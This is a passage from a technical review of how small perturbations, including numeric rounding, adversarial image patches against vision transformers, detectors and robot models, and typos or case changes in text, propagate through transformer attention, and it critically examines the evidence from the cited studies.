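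*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. How much the answers differed between these settings depended largely on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. FP16 also has 16 bits but rounds eight times as finely, and the 32-bit format FP32 is far more precise than either. On 500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers diverged between settings on over 90 per cent of problems in BF16 and 2.2 per cent in FP32.

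Different wording often doesn't change the result. On those 500 problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.0 percentage points across the 12 settings. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, or fewer than three problems, and the length of the model's answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Answer length varied much less for models that don't write out long reasoning, but Yuan and colleagues capped those models at 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models at 32,768.

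Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model 100 school mathematics problems in both 16-bit formats. It solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 9 were solved only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so rounding changed whether the answer was right on 19 problems. On a set of programming tasks, the same model wrote identical text in both formats in only 26 per cent of cases, but the programs' test results matched in 98 per cent.

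### Near-ties between two tokens

In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, Du and colleagues found slightly smaller internal errors where a token flipped, although the amplification argument would imply larger ones. The model's answers to 59 of 100 problems differed between BF16 and FP16. At the step where those answers diverged, the difference between the last layer's hidden states had an average length of 1.02, compared with 1.14 in the answers that stayed the same.

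The two groups differed in the gap between the two highest logits, the numbers that the final softmax turns into probabilities. The gap averaged 0.04 where the answers diverged and 5.7 where they didn't. A gap of 0.04 makes the leading token only 4 per cent more probable than the runner-up, while a gap of 5.7 makes it about 300 times as probable.

The exact condition for a flip is simple. If *z*₁ is the highest logit and *z*₂ the logit of another token, the other token overtakes when

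$$\Delta z_2-\Delta z_1>z_1-z_2 .$$

Rounding typically changed a logit by about 0.026. Errors of this size could close a gap of 0.02 between two logits, but not a gap of 5.7, which is more than 200 times the typical change.

Du and colleagues estimate that nearly 98 per cent of this disturbance in the logits comes from rounding in the final matrix multiplication rather than from the layers before it. The estimate combines a worst-case figure for the layers with a typical one for the final matrix, so it gives only an order of magnitude. To test this directly, they recomputed the final step in FP32 whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other, which raised the share of identical answers from 41 to 63 per cent.

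Only 30 of the 59 diverging answers had a gap that narrow. Du and colleagues attribute the other 29 to errors that built up earlier in the network. When they used a much coarser 8-bit format throughout the model, those earlier errors dominated, and repairing the final step raised agreement by only one percentage point.

### Predicting rounding errors from attention

A theory of these earlier errors gives attention a more specific role. Baek, in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, presented at the AISTATS machine learning conference in 2026, derives a bound on rounding errors in transformers that train with low-precision numbers. The contribution of attention is proportional to the size of a single rounding error times

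$$\kappa_{\text{softmax}}\,(1+\kappa_{\text{score}})\,\kappa(V)\,\lVert W_O\rVert .$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the softmax rows are, the second depends on the scale of the attention scores, and the third depends on the conditioning of the values, meaning how easily they magnify relative errors. *W<sub>O</sub>* is the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. Because the factors multiply, a sensitive softmax increases the error more when the scores are also large. Normalisation adds a separate term. Baek also proves that residual connections reduce how much errors build up with depth.

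Baek tested the theory on a small vision transformer learning to classify CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The highest softmax sensitivity rose 16 to 24 training steps before the rounding error did, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.82. This is evidence that rounding errors grow partly through the weight path, but something else that changes during training, such as growing matrices, could explain both increases. Baek also adjusted the small constant ε in layer normalisation, which lowered the loss late in training by about 0.01. That intervention left attention alone, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

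Another version of the paper, *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025), extends the tests to GPT-2. On this model, the combined score tracks the difference between low-precision and FP32 results. It also helps identify which layers cause the difference, so that a limited amount of extra precision can be used where it helps most.

### How attention sinks may damp a change

Language models often give much of their attention to the first token, which in many models only marks the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this attention sink limits the spread of perturbations. A head that gives 80 per cent of its weight to the first token leaves 20 per cent for the others. If they keep their relative shares, each has a fifth of the weight it would have without the sink.

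The sink adds little to the output, even with a large attention weight, because its value vector is small. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens, but its keys attract attention because they point in a similar direction to the queries. The causal mask prevents changes later in the text from affecting this token.

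Barbero and colleagues support their argument with a bound on how much token *i* in the input can affect token *j* after *L* layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)} .$$

A path visits one token per layer, and the attention weights along it are multiplied together. Each *ā* adds up the weights from all heads, plus a term for the residual connection if the path stays at the same token. *C* depends on the learned matrices. A sink reduces the weights between ordinary tokens, and these reductions multiply along a path. If it cuts each weight to a fifth, a path with three moves between tokens contributes 1/125 as much to the bound.

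The proof holds the attention weights fixed, so it covers only the value path. For tiny changes, a sink also damps the weight path, because the effect of changing a token's key is proportional to the weight that token already has. A sink offers much less protection against large changes. A token with 1 per cent of the weight needs a score increase of 4.6 to reach one half. If a sink reduces the token's weight to 0.2 per cent, the required increase rises only to 6.2.

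In a direct test, Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and compared the hidden states of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, before and after. The change spread much further when they removed the token that marks the beginning of the text. But they tested only one pair of texts, and removing the token may have damaged the model in other ways, which could make it more sensitive for reasons unrelated to damping. When they trained small models that always had this kind of token first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

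The same problem affects the attention-window experiment. Barbero and colleagues cite a finding by Xiao and colleagues that sliding-window models need to keep attending to the first tokens to perform well. A short window excludes those tokens, which might contribute to the almost immediate divergence. This can't be the whole explanation, because intermediate windows also exclude the first token, and the texts never diverged with those windows.

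If sinks exist to limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they were. Among models of about 120 million parameters trained on the same total amount of text, sinks hardly formed when the training sequences had 128 tokens, but became common with longer ones. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average was 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model. These results fit the damping theory, but they don't measure how much sinks reduce the effect of a perturbation.

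Attending to a sink can also keep a head inactive. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the beginning-of-text token by default, but attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Adding a single apostrophe can therefore activate this head, although most changes to the text would leave it inactive.

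## Experiments that redirect attention with a small image patch

Rounding errors and random vectors are not chosen to move attention, so their effects are a poor guide to how far a deliberate change can move it. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) changed only one small square of a picture. Their attack, Attention-Fool, targets the weight path by searching for pixels that make as many tokens as possible attend to that square. A square of 16 by 16 pixels cut the accuracy of one vision transformer from 85 per cent to almost zero, but it is harder to establish how much of that drop came from the redirected attention.

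### One key that attracts every query

A key gets a high score if it extends far in the direction of the query. When Lovisotto and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of trained vision transformers, the queries formed one cluster and the keys another. All the queries therefore lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key in that direction raises its score with all of them at once. If the queries pointed in many different directions, moving a key towards some of them would move it away from others. The plots show heads picked because their attention changed a lot, so they don't establish that most heads have these clusters.

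To find out when the attack is easy, they built an artificial attention head. Every entry of every token comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Each query is its token multiplied by −*w*, and each key is its token multiplied by *w*, so the two clusters have opposite centres. The attacker may change each entry of one token by at most ε, and succeeds if at least 95 per cent of the queries give that token 99 per cent or more of their attention. Lowering every entry by ε raises the token's score with a typical query by about

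$$w^2\,\mu\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{d_k}.$$

This matches Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that a smaller change is enough when the projection weights *w* are larger, when the keys have more entries, or when the mean of the inputs is further from zero. With 64 entries and both *w* and μ equal to 1, the score rises by 8ε, and a mean of 3 triples that. Larger weights help less than *w*² suggests, because they also spread out the other scores, which the changed token's score must exceed. Longer keys help because ε limits each entry separately, so changing more entries allows a longer total change. If the Euclidean length of the change were fixed instead, the number of entries would make no difference.

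Trained transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their keys have many entries, and the learned offsets in layer normalisation shift the inputs away from a mean of zero. Training also enlarges the projection weights. In the first layer of an untrained base-size model, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the most they can stretch a vector, is about 0.8. After training, it is 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, two vision transformers of the same size. In the sixth layer, it is 1.2 before training, and 4.8 in ViT-B and 29 in DeiT-B after training.

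### Why standard attacks missed the weight path

A standard attack starts from random pixels and adjusts them over many steps. At each step, it raises or lowers each pixel value according to the sign of the derivative of the model's error. Lovisotto and colleagues split this derivative at each attention layer into a part that passes through the values and a part that passes through the attention weights. In the first six layers of the vision transformers, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. The part through the values therefore nearly always determines the sign, and the attack in effect treats the attention weights as fixed.

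A token with little attention weight can still receive most of the weight in a row of the attention matrix if its score rises far enough, but a gradient-based search may never raise the score that far because the first steps improve the objective so little.

The 20-fold figure is a median for the earlier layers. In the last layer, the ratio of the weight path to the value path over 100 images reached 0.25 in ViT-B and 0.47 in the smaller ViT-S, so the weight path was only two to four times weaker. The median also doesn't show how the most sensitive heads behave.

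Attention-Fool gives the search a second goal, raising the scores between the queries and the patch's key. It works on the scores before the softmax, where the derivative doesn't vanish when the weight is small. One version targets all the queries, and another targets only the class token's query.

### Results on image classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images. It covers exactly one token, which is 0.5 per cent of a 224-pixel picture or 0.17 per cent of a 384-pixel one. Its pixels can take any value, so a person can easily see it. ViT is the original vision transformer, and DeiT is a version whose training recipe needs less data. T and B stand for the tiny and base sizes. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, so it has no attention to target.

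The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The attention goal is the class-token version. Momentum improves the search by averaging the derivatives of successive steps.

| Model | No attack | Standard attack | Plus attention goal | Standard with momentum | Momentum plus attention goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |
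| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

In ViT-B, the attention goal lowered robust accuracy from 13.5 to 2.6 per cent, or 109 more wrong answers. But adding momentum to the search, without the attention goal, lowered it to 3.1 per cent, and in the DeiT models momentum lowered accuracy far more than the attention goal did. So a better search can find many harmful patches without targeting attention. Those patches may still redirect attention, so the gain from the attention goal doesn't measure how much of the damage comes from redirected attention.

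The attention goal helped the attacker little against DeiT-B, fooling 23 more images without momentum and 37 more with it. The version that targets all queries even weakened the momentum attack, leaving 19.3 per cent of the images correctly classified. The patch's position also mattered. With the patch in the centre of the image, the attention goal strengthened the attack by 8 to 9 points. DeiT-B was harder to fool than ViT-B even though it has larger singular values in all six layers measured, so large projection weights alone don't predict vulnerability.

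Raising the patch's scores doesn't guarantee a wrong answer either. Attention-Fool rescales the queries and keys so that their average length is the same in every head. When Lovisotto and colleagues skipped this step, ViT-B classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly, almost as many as without an attack. They suspect the scores of different heads were no longer comparable without this rescaling.

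The attention goal also made little consistent difference when the attacker wanted a specific wrong class. With momentum, it raised the success rate from 42.7 to 43.6 per cent in ViT-B and from 75.2 to 77.1 per cent in DeiT-B. Without momentum, it lowered the rate in ViT-B from 30.0 to 19.5 per cent. One possible reason is that drawing attention to the patch hides the evidence for the right class, but which wrong class the model chooses depends on the value that the patch supplies. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest instead that the two goals needed to be weighted differently, and note that they tried only one target class.

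DeiT-T still classified about a fifth of the images correctly under the standard attack, but none under the strongest one. A failed attack is therefore little evidence that a model is robust.

### The Patch-Fool attack

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar idea at about the same time. It picked the patch that received the most attention in the fifth layer, then searched for pixels that would both mislead the classifier and increase the attention weights on that patch. On 2,500 ImageNet images, the robust accuracy of DeiT-B was 24.8 per cent with a randomly chosen patch, 22.1 with the most-attended patch, and 19.0 when the search also aimed to increase attention. Using attention to choose the patch and guide the search therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and the rest of the drop came from being free to change every pixel in a patch.

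The attention goal could also weaken the attack. When Fu and colleagues simply added it to the classification goal, robust accuracy was 63.5 per cent, because the two goals often required conflicting changes to the pixels. The attention goal helped only after they removed the conflicting part of the derivative.

Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the softmax. Patch-Fool's objective is to increase the attention weights after the softmax, whose derivative is tiny for a token with little weight. When they used this objective in their own search, DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 52.9 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent under their own objective. This test compares only the objectives, since it left out the choice of patch and the optimiser that Fu and colleagues used.

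The size of the change mattered much more than the attention goal. DeiT-S, a smaller model, kept only 6.3 per cent of its answers when the pixels of one patch could take any value. It kept 66.8 per cent when each pixel could change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, and at that strength it was more robust than a comparable convolutional network. In an example from Fu and colleagues, very small changes across the whole image barely altered the attention maps, while repainting one patch altered them visibly. Both results are consistent with a token needing a large rise in score to capture a row of the attention matrix.

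### Missing objects far from the patch

The best evidence for the weight path comes from experiments on DETR, a transformer that finds and labels the objects in a picture. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of at least 625 tokens. An encoder then passes information between the tokens, and a decoder uses the result to predict boxes and labels. Detection is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds more of the objects, places the boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

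Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch near the top left corner of each of 100 images, covering less than 0.64 per cent of the image. They ignored any box that lay mostly under the patch, so the score reflects objects elsewhere. In some runs, they optimized the patch only to draw the first encoder layer's queries to a single token under it, without considering DETR's predictions.

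| Convolutional network in DETR | No attack | Standard attack | First-layer attention only | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

In the ResNet-101 version, a patch aimed only at first-layer attention suppressed almost every detection. The effect was less reliable with ResNet-50. With patches of 48 by 48 pixels, on the coarser grid, aiming only at attention worked no better than the standard attack, and on the finer grid it worked worse.

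To trace the cause, they replaced the targeted token with the same token from the clean image and ran the rest of the encoder. After the attention-only attack on the ResNet-101 version, this swap raised mAP from 2.1 back to 50.7. After a standard attack, it raised mAP only from about 32 to 33. A single altered token therefore caused nearly all the detection losses from the attention-only attack.

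The swap doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights, though, because it restores the token's value along with its key. When a token's score and value both change, the product of the two changes can outweigh either one alone. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted the first layer because they expected large outputs from the convolutional network to make that layer fragile. A token with unusually large entries is likely to have a large value as well as a key that draws attention, so the redirected attention may have caused the errors by passing an abnormal value to all the other tokens.

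### Scrambling attention across the whole picture

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) changed every pixel instead of adding a patch. They changed each by no more than 8 of 255 brightness steps, which they describe as imperceptible. They searched for changes that push the last encoder layer's attention scores for tokens on detected objects towards a scrambled pattern. They ignored the detector's output in this search.

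They tried four patterns on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard object detection dataset. Besides DETR, they attacked DINO-Swin-L, a newer detector with deformable attention, in which each query reads from a few computed positions instead of every token. The last two rows of the table come from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025). That attack targets the detector's predictions rather than its attention weights, and the "attention" in the title is a learned weighting of the pixels.

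| Goal of the search | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same size | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Equal attention to everything | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Reversed order of scores | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Most attention to the least-attended token | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Shuffled scores | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Wrong predictions | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| No detections at all | 4.5 | 2.4 |

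All four patterns nearly eliminated detection in DETR. Attention-Fool is designed to concentrate attention on one token, but equal attention, the opposite pattern, was also harmful. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself.

The controls don't support such a firm conclusion. Random noise isn't aimed at any target, so its harmlessness shows only that the search matters. A better control would search just as hard for a perturbation that changes another internal quantity, such as the values or the feed-forward outputs. The attacks on the predictions come closest to this, and they removed about nine tenths of DETR's mAP. In DINO-Swin-L, the attack that aimed for no detections did more damage than the attacks using two of the four attention patterns. In a DINO detector with a ResNet-50, it left an mAP of 1.5, while the equal-attention attack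 left 4.18. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their results only with the attack that aims for wrong predictions.

A perturbation of the whole image also changes every token's value by the time it reaches the last encoder layer. Jayasundara and colleagues optimised a perturbation against DETR's attention and applied it to the DINO detector, which uses the same type of convolutional network but computes attention differently. DINO's mAP still fell from 49.2 to 12.2, so some of the damage may arise in the convolutional features and not in attention. They leave open how corrupted attention leads to wrong predictions.

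One test supports the explanation of why standard attacks miss the weight path. When the search optimized for equal weights after the softmax instead of equal scores before it, DETR's mAP was 7.96 instead of 0.97.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports similar damage from a search with a related goal, which is to push the last layer's attention map away from its clean pattern. This moves attention from important tokens to less relevant ones and impairs the model's performance.

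An attacker can capture attention even when each query reads from only some of the tokens. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, 2025) describes an attack on detectors with deformable attention that uses two patches. One steers attention towards the other, which contains the misleading content. The attack changes less than 1 per cent of the picture and reduces average precision on COCO to zero. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) argues that a patch has better uses than drawing attention from the whole picture, and that earlier attacks overlooked the decoder's attention to the encoder's tokens.

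An attack's success may also depend on how concentrated attention was beforehand. *PatchGuard* (2025) argues that a layer is easier to attack when each token attends to only a few others. This fits the rule that a token's influence is proportional to the weight it already has. Among brain scans grouped by how widely the last layer spread its attention, the groups with wider attention lost less accuracy under attack. However, the groups contain different scans, so another difference between them could explain the result.

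### Models that combine pictures and words

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture by attending to both the picture's tokens and the question's. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied perturbed pictures that make such a model give a fixed reply whatever the question. With an ordinary attack, some heads in the middle layers shifted their attention from the question to the picture. When the question was changed, this shift persisted in cases where the model still gave the fixed reply and broke down in cases where it didn't.

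Wang and colleagues then made the attention shift an explicit goal and compared results with and without it. In InternVL-2.5, the altered picture produced the fixed reply to the original question every time, with or without the attention goal. For unrelated questions, the success rate was 99.6 per cent with the goal and 14.0 per cent without it. Explicitly redirecting attention was therefore not needed to cause a wrong answer to the original question, but it made the error depend far less on which question was asked.

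In models that control robots, patches can capture attention even when the attacker doesn't design them to. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that in the first layer of OpenVLA, the words of an instruction attended mainly to an adversarial patch, and much less to the relevant objects and the robot arm. Patches of random noise left attention largely stable.

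*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) measured a similar shift in the robot models π0 and π0.5. Its patch covers about 2 per cent of the view from the robot's wrist camera. The word for the target object gave 28 to 33 per cent of its attention to the patch region, compared with 1.7 per cent in the clean view. The patch made π0 fail 99.8 per cent of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

Besides attention, the way these models produce a movement may also contribute to those failures. They do it in ten successive steps, which can amplify an error after the patch is gone. Tae and Lee designed the patch to disturb the first step. When they showed the model the patch at a single early step and the clean picture at all the others, the error shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

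### How often harmful patches arise

A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, but not how likely one is to occur without an attacker. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels can take about 10<sup>1,850</sup> forms, and an attacker needs to find only one that works.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared optimised patches with natural corruption. They applied 15 types of natural corruption at the highest severity to randomly chosen patches of images that DeiT-small had classified correctly. The model misclassified 1.8 per cent of the images when 32 of the 196 patches were corrupted, and 7.4 per cent when 96 were. A single optimised patch caused errors on 61.5 per cent of images, and two caused errors on 95.4 per cent.

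Attention maps suggest a reason for the contrast. DeiT attended less to naturally corrupted patches when they covered the main object, which helped to limit their effect. Optimised patches attracted attention, but most attention usually stayed on the object. Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly the score for the correct class depended on each pixel. An optimised patch accounted for about 2 per cent of the total in DeiT-small, roughly four times its share of the picture. A patch can apparently change the prediction without receiving most of the attention.

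The optimised patches were also fragile. When Gu and colleagues shifted them by one pixel, so that they no longer lined up with tokens, their success rate in DeiT-small fell to about 0.3 per cent. With a shift of exactly one token width, the rate was 8 per cent. The patches rarely worked on other pictures or models. Tae and Lee's single patch, however, worked across tasks and scenes, though it was always placed on the same part of the robot.

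Harmful patches are common enough to be found without derivatives. Lovisotto and colleagues also ran a random search that used none, and the patches it found lowered accuracy from 85.0 to 49.8 per cent in ViT-B and from 82.0 to 57.3 per cent in DeiT-B. Unlike ordinary dirt on a lens, though, these patches were selected from many candidates for the damage they do.

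## Experiments with changed letters and words

Typos are accidental, unlike the image patches an attacker chooses to cause errors. But even one wrong letter can greatly change a network's input, because it can change which tokens the network receives.

### One extra letter

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave language models a definition and asked them to name the word. For "a young swan", the answer is "cygnet". The word "young" is a single token, but an extra letter can split it into two tokens.

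| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| a young swan | a / young / swan |
| a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan |

The misspelling replaces the embedding of "young" with those of "you" and "neg", which the network learned from quite different words. Under a causal mask, the four tokens have ten attention scores, seven of which involve "you" or "neg". Because "you" can't attend to "neg", its hidden state contains no sign of the misspelling. Only "neg" and later tokens can combine information from both pieces. "Swan" keeps its embedding but moves one position further from "a", which changes the score between them in models that encode distance.

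A changed word could cause a wrong answer because the tokenizer splits it unusually, even if its letters still identify it, because its letters no longer convey its meaning, or because later tokens now attend to the wrong ones. An ordinary typo can cause all three problems at once, so researchers need controls to separate them.

### Splitting words without misspelling them

In one control, Tsuji and colleagues split correctly spelt words, for example "young" into "y" and "oung". They then compared how strongly neurons (the intermediate values inside the feed-forward blocks) responded to clean, split and misspelt text, and selected the 0.5 per cent with the largest extra response to misspelling.

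Switching these neurons off in Google's Gemma 2 2B model lowered its accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86 to 73 per cent. Accuracy on definitions without typos fell further, from 100 to 84 per cent, so the neurons aren't specific to typos. Switching off random neurons made little difference. Some attention heads also respond to typos, and Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these heads help to recover the word by drawing on the wider context rather than on particular tokens. A shift in attention after a typo can therefore help the model to recover the intended word.

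Capital letters offer another control, because they change the tokens but not the spelling. In Llama 3's vocabulary, "running" is one token, "RUNNING" is two and "RuNnInG" is five. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect attention and accuracy. Putting the whole text in capitals gave Qwen2.5-7B about 8 per cent more tokens but hardly changed its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 39.1 to 39.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and stayed at 88.0 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

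Alternating capitals did more harm. When Dillitzer and colleagues applied them to everything except the correct answer, the number of tokens rose by 21 per cent, and accuracy fell to 38.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 81.2 per cent on ARC-Challenge. Text in alternating capitals is rarer than text in full capitals, so the model has probably learned what "RUN" followed by "NING" means but has had little training on the fragments of "RuNnInG". This suggests that an unfamiliar split can reduce accuracy, although the model kept most of its accuracy even here.

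*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares seven kinds of prompt changes across 11 models. Changed prompts are more likely to cause sensitivity when more of their tokens no longer line up with the original's. This is consistent with tokenisation playing a role, although these prompts may also differ more in content.

### Six ways to corrupt the same text

In experiments with GPT-2, Chan and colleagues corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and measured the text difference and the prediction error. The text difference is the number of edits needed to turn the continuation generated from the clean text into the one generated from the corrupted text, divided by the length of the longer continuation. The prediction error was 3.9 on clean text.

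| Corruption | Text difference at 5% | Text difference at 30% | Prediction error at 5% | Prediction error at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

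Changed letters look far worse than changed words at 5 per cent because the first two rows count characters, while the others count tokens or words. If each character has a 5 per cent chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one error. It is fairer to compare this text with one in which 23 per cent of the words are random, and the damage is then about the same. GPT-2 seems to get little help from the letters that remain unchanged.

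The prediction error appears to be an average over the corrupted text itself, so it also includes the model's error on the random tokens. If the model assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, its error on each random token would be 10.8. Replacing 30 per cent of the tokens would then raise the average from 3.9 to 6.0 even if every other prediction stayed as good as before. A large part of the measured rise may therefore not come from a disturbance spreading through the network.

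The text difference avoids this problem and gives some idea of how much lost meaning matters. At 30 per cent, random words produce a difference of 0.57 and synonyms 0.42. Some of this gap may arise because many words, such as "the", have no synonym. Dictionary synonyms also often don't fit the sentence, so using them loses some meaning too.

Shuffling reorders the tokens within one stretch of the passage but keeps all of them. The original word embeddings all still enter the first layer, so any disturbance must come from their changed positions, which affect both what the tokens attend to and what the text means. At both rates, shuffling changed the generated text less than any other corruption did.

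Chan and colleagues also used derivatives to choose replacement tokens that would raise the prediction error, and compared them with random tokens at the same positions. With up to 30 per cent of the tokens replaced, the chosen tokens raised GPT-2's error to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for random ones, but the text difference was only slightly larger, at 0.64 compared with 0.57. All six models they tested, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, showed the same pattern. The gap between chosen and random changes was much smaller for text than for images, where chosen patches did severe damage and random noise did little. This is probably because any token swap is already a large change.

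### Heads that pass on damage and heads that offset it

Corrupted text affects attention heads differently. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, tended to spread their attention more widely under all six corruptions, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61, probably because corruption destroys the matches they rely on. Under shuffling, heads that normally attend to the previous token tended to change in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.67.

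These shifts are a poor guide to which heads carry the damage. When Chan and colleagues copied the clean output of single heads into a corrupted run, the best predictor of recovery was a head's copying score, which measures how strongly its value and output matrices favour the token it attends to. The score's correlation with recovery in prediction error was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling, and was still 0.73 and 0.51 after they accounted for the head's layer and the size of its matrices. Three scores based on where a head attends had correlations between −0.17 and 0.25. Recovery therefore depended more on what a head passes on than on its usual attention pattern. But restoring a head's output restores its attention weights and values together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

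*Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, a blog post by Emily Liu (2026), one of Chan's co-authors, tests how individual attention heads affect the output when the input is corrupted. Liu picked the heads in the smallest GPT-2 whose attention entropy changed most under corruption and switched them off one at a time. With random characters in the text, switching off either of two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the output for clean text, so these heads seem to pass on the damage. With shuffled tokens, switching off either of two heads moved the output further away, so these seem to offset the damage.

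With random tokens, no head mattered much, although Liu had chosen the heads for their large attention changes. A large shift in attention therefore poorly predicts whether a head causes damage. Liu describes the evidence as tentative. The experiment covers only a few heads, and its threshold for counting an effect is very low, at 0.15 per cent of the output difference. Other heads may also partly compensate for a missing one.

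Liu also measured how similar the hidden states for corrupted text were to those for clean text, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. With half the text corrupted, the similarity was about 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffling and 0.60 to 0.70 for random tokens, and the largest differences appeared in the middle and late layers. For random characters, similarity in the early layers fell to about 0.7 even at low rates of corruption, partly because the text was split into different tokens.

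### More attention and fewer right answers

Dillitzer and colleagues provide the clearest case of attention and accuracy diverging. They changed the letter case of only the correct answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The attention figures are the answer's share of attention in the last layer, excluding special tokens and system prompts.

| Correct answer written in | MMLU-Pro attention | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ARC attention | ARC accuracy |
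|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1.7% | 29.6% | 3.4% | 72.7% |
| Capitals | 2.2% | 44.2% | 4.4% | 83.8% |
| Alternating capitals | 2.7% | 20.4% | 5.3% | 43.6% |

Alternating capitals led to the most attention on the right answer but the fewest correct outputs. If wrong outputs came mainly from too little attention to the relevant words, accuracy should have risen. A plausible explanation is that attention to a garbled word passes on a garbled value vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, hidden states in a late layer had an average similarity to the originals of 0.50 with capitals and 0.34 with alternating capitals.

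Some of the change in accuracy may come from how the answer options look, though, rather than from a loss of understanding. In a multiple-choice question, a model may treat capitals on one option as a hint, or avoid an option that looks garbled. If models avoided garbled options, garbling everything except the right answer should raise accuracy. It didn't do so consistently, but that change garbled the question too.

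The attention figures add up the attention to all the tokens in the answer, so they could rise simply because alternating capitals split the answer into more tokens. To rule this out, Dillitzer and colleagues looked at sentences in which, by their description, neither the number nor the identity of the tokens changed. Attention to the target still rose by 2.35 percentage points with alternating capitals and 0.54 with full capitals. A model that receives identical tokens must produce identical attention, so presumably only the number of tokens stayed the same. If so, the result suggests that the larger number of tokens does not fully explain the effect.

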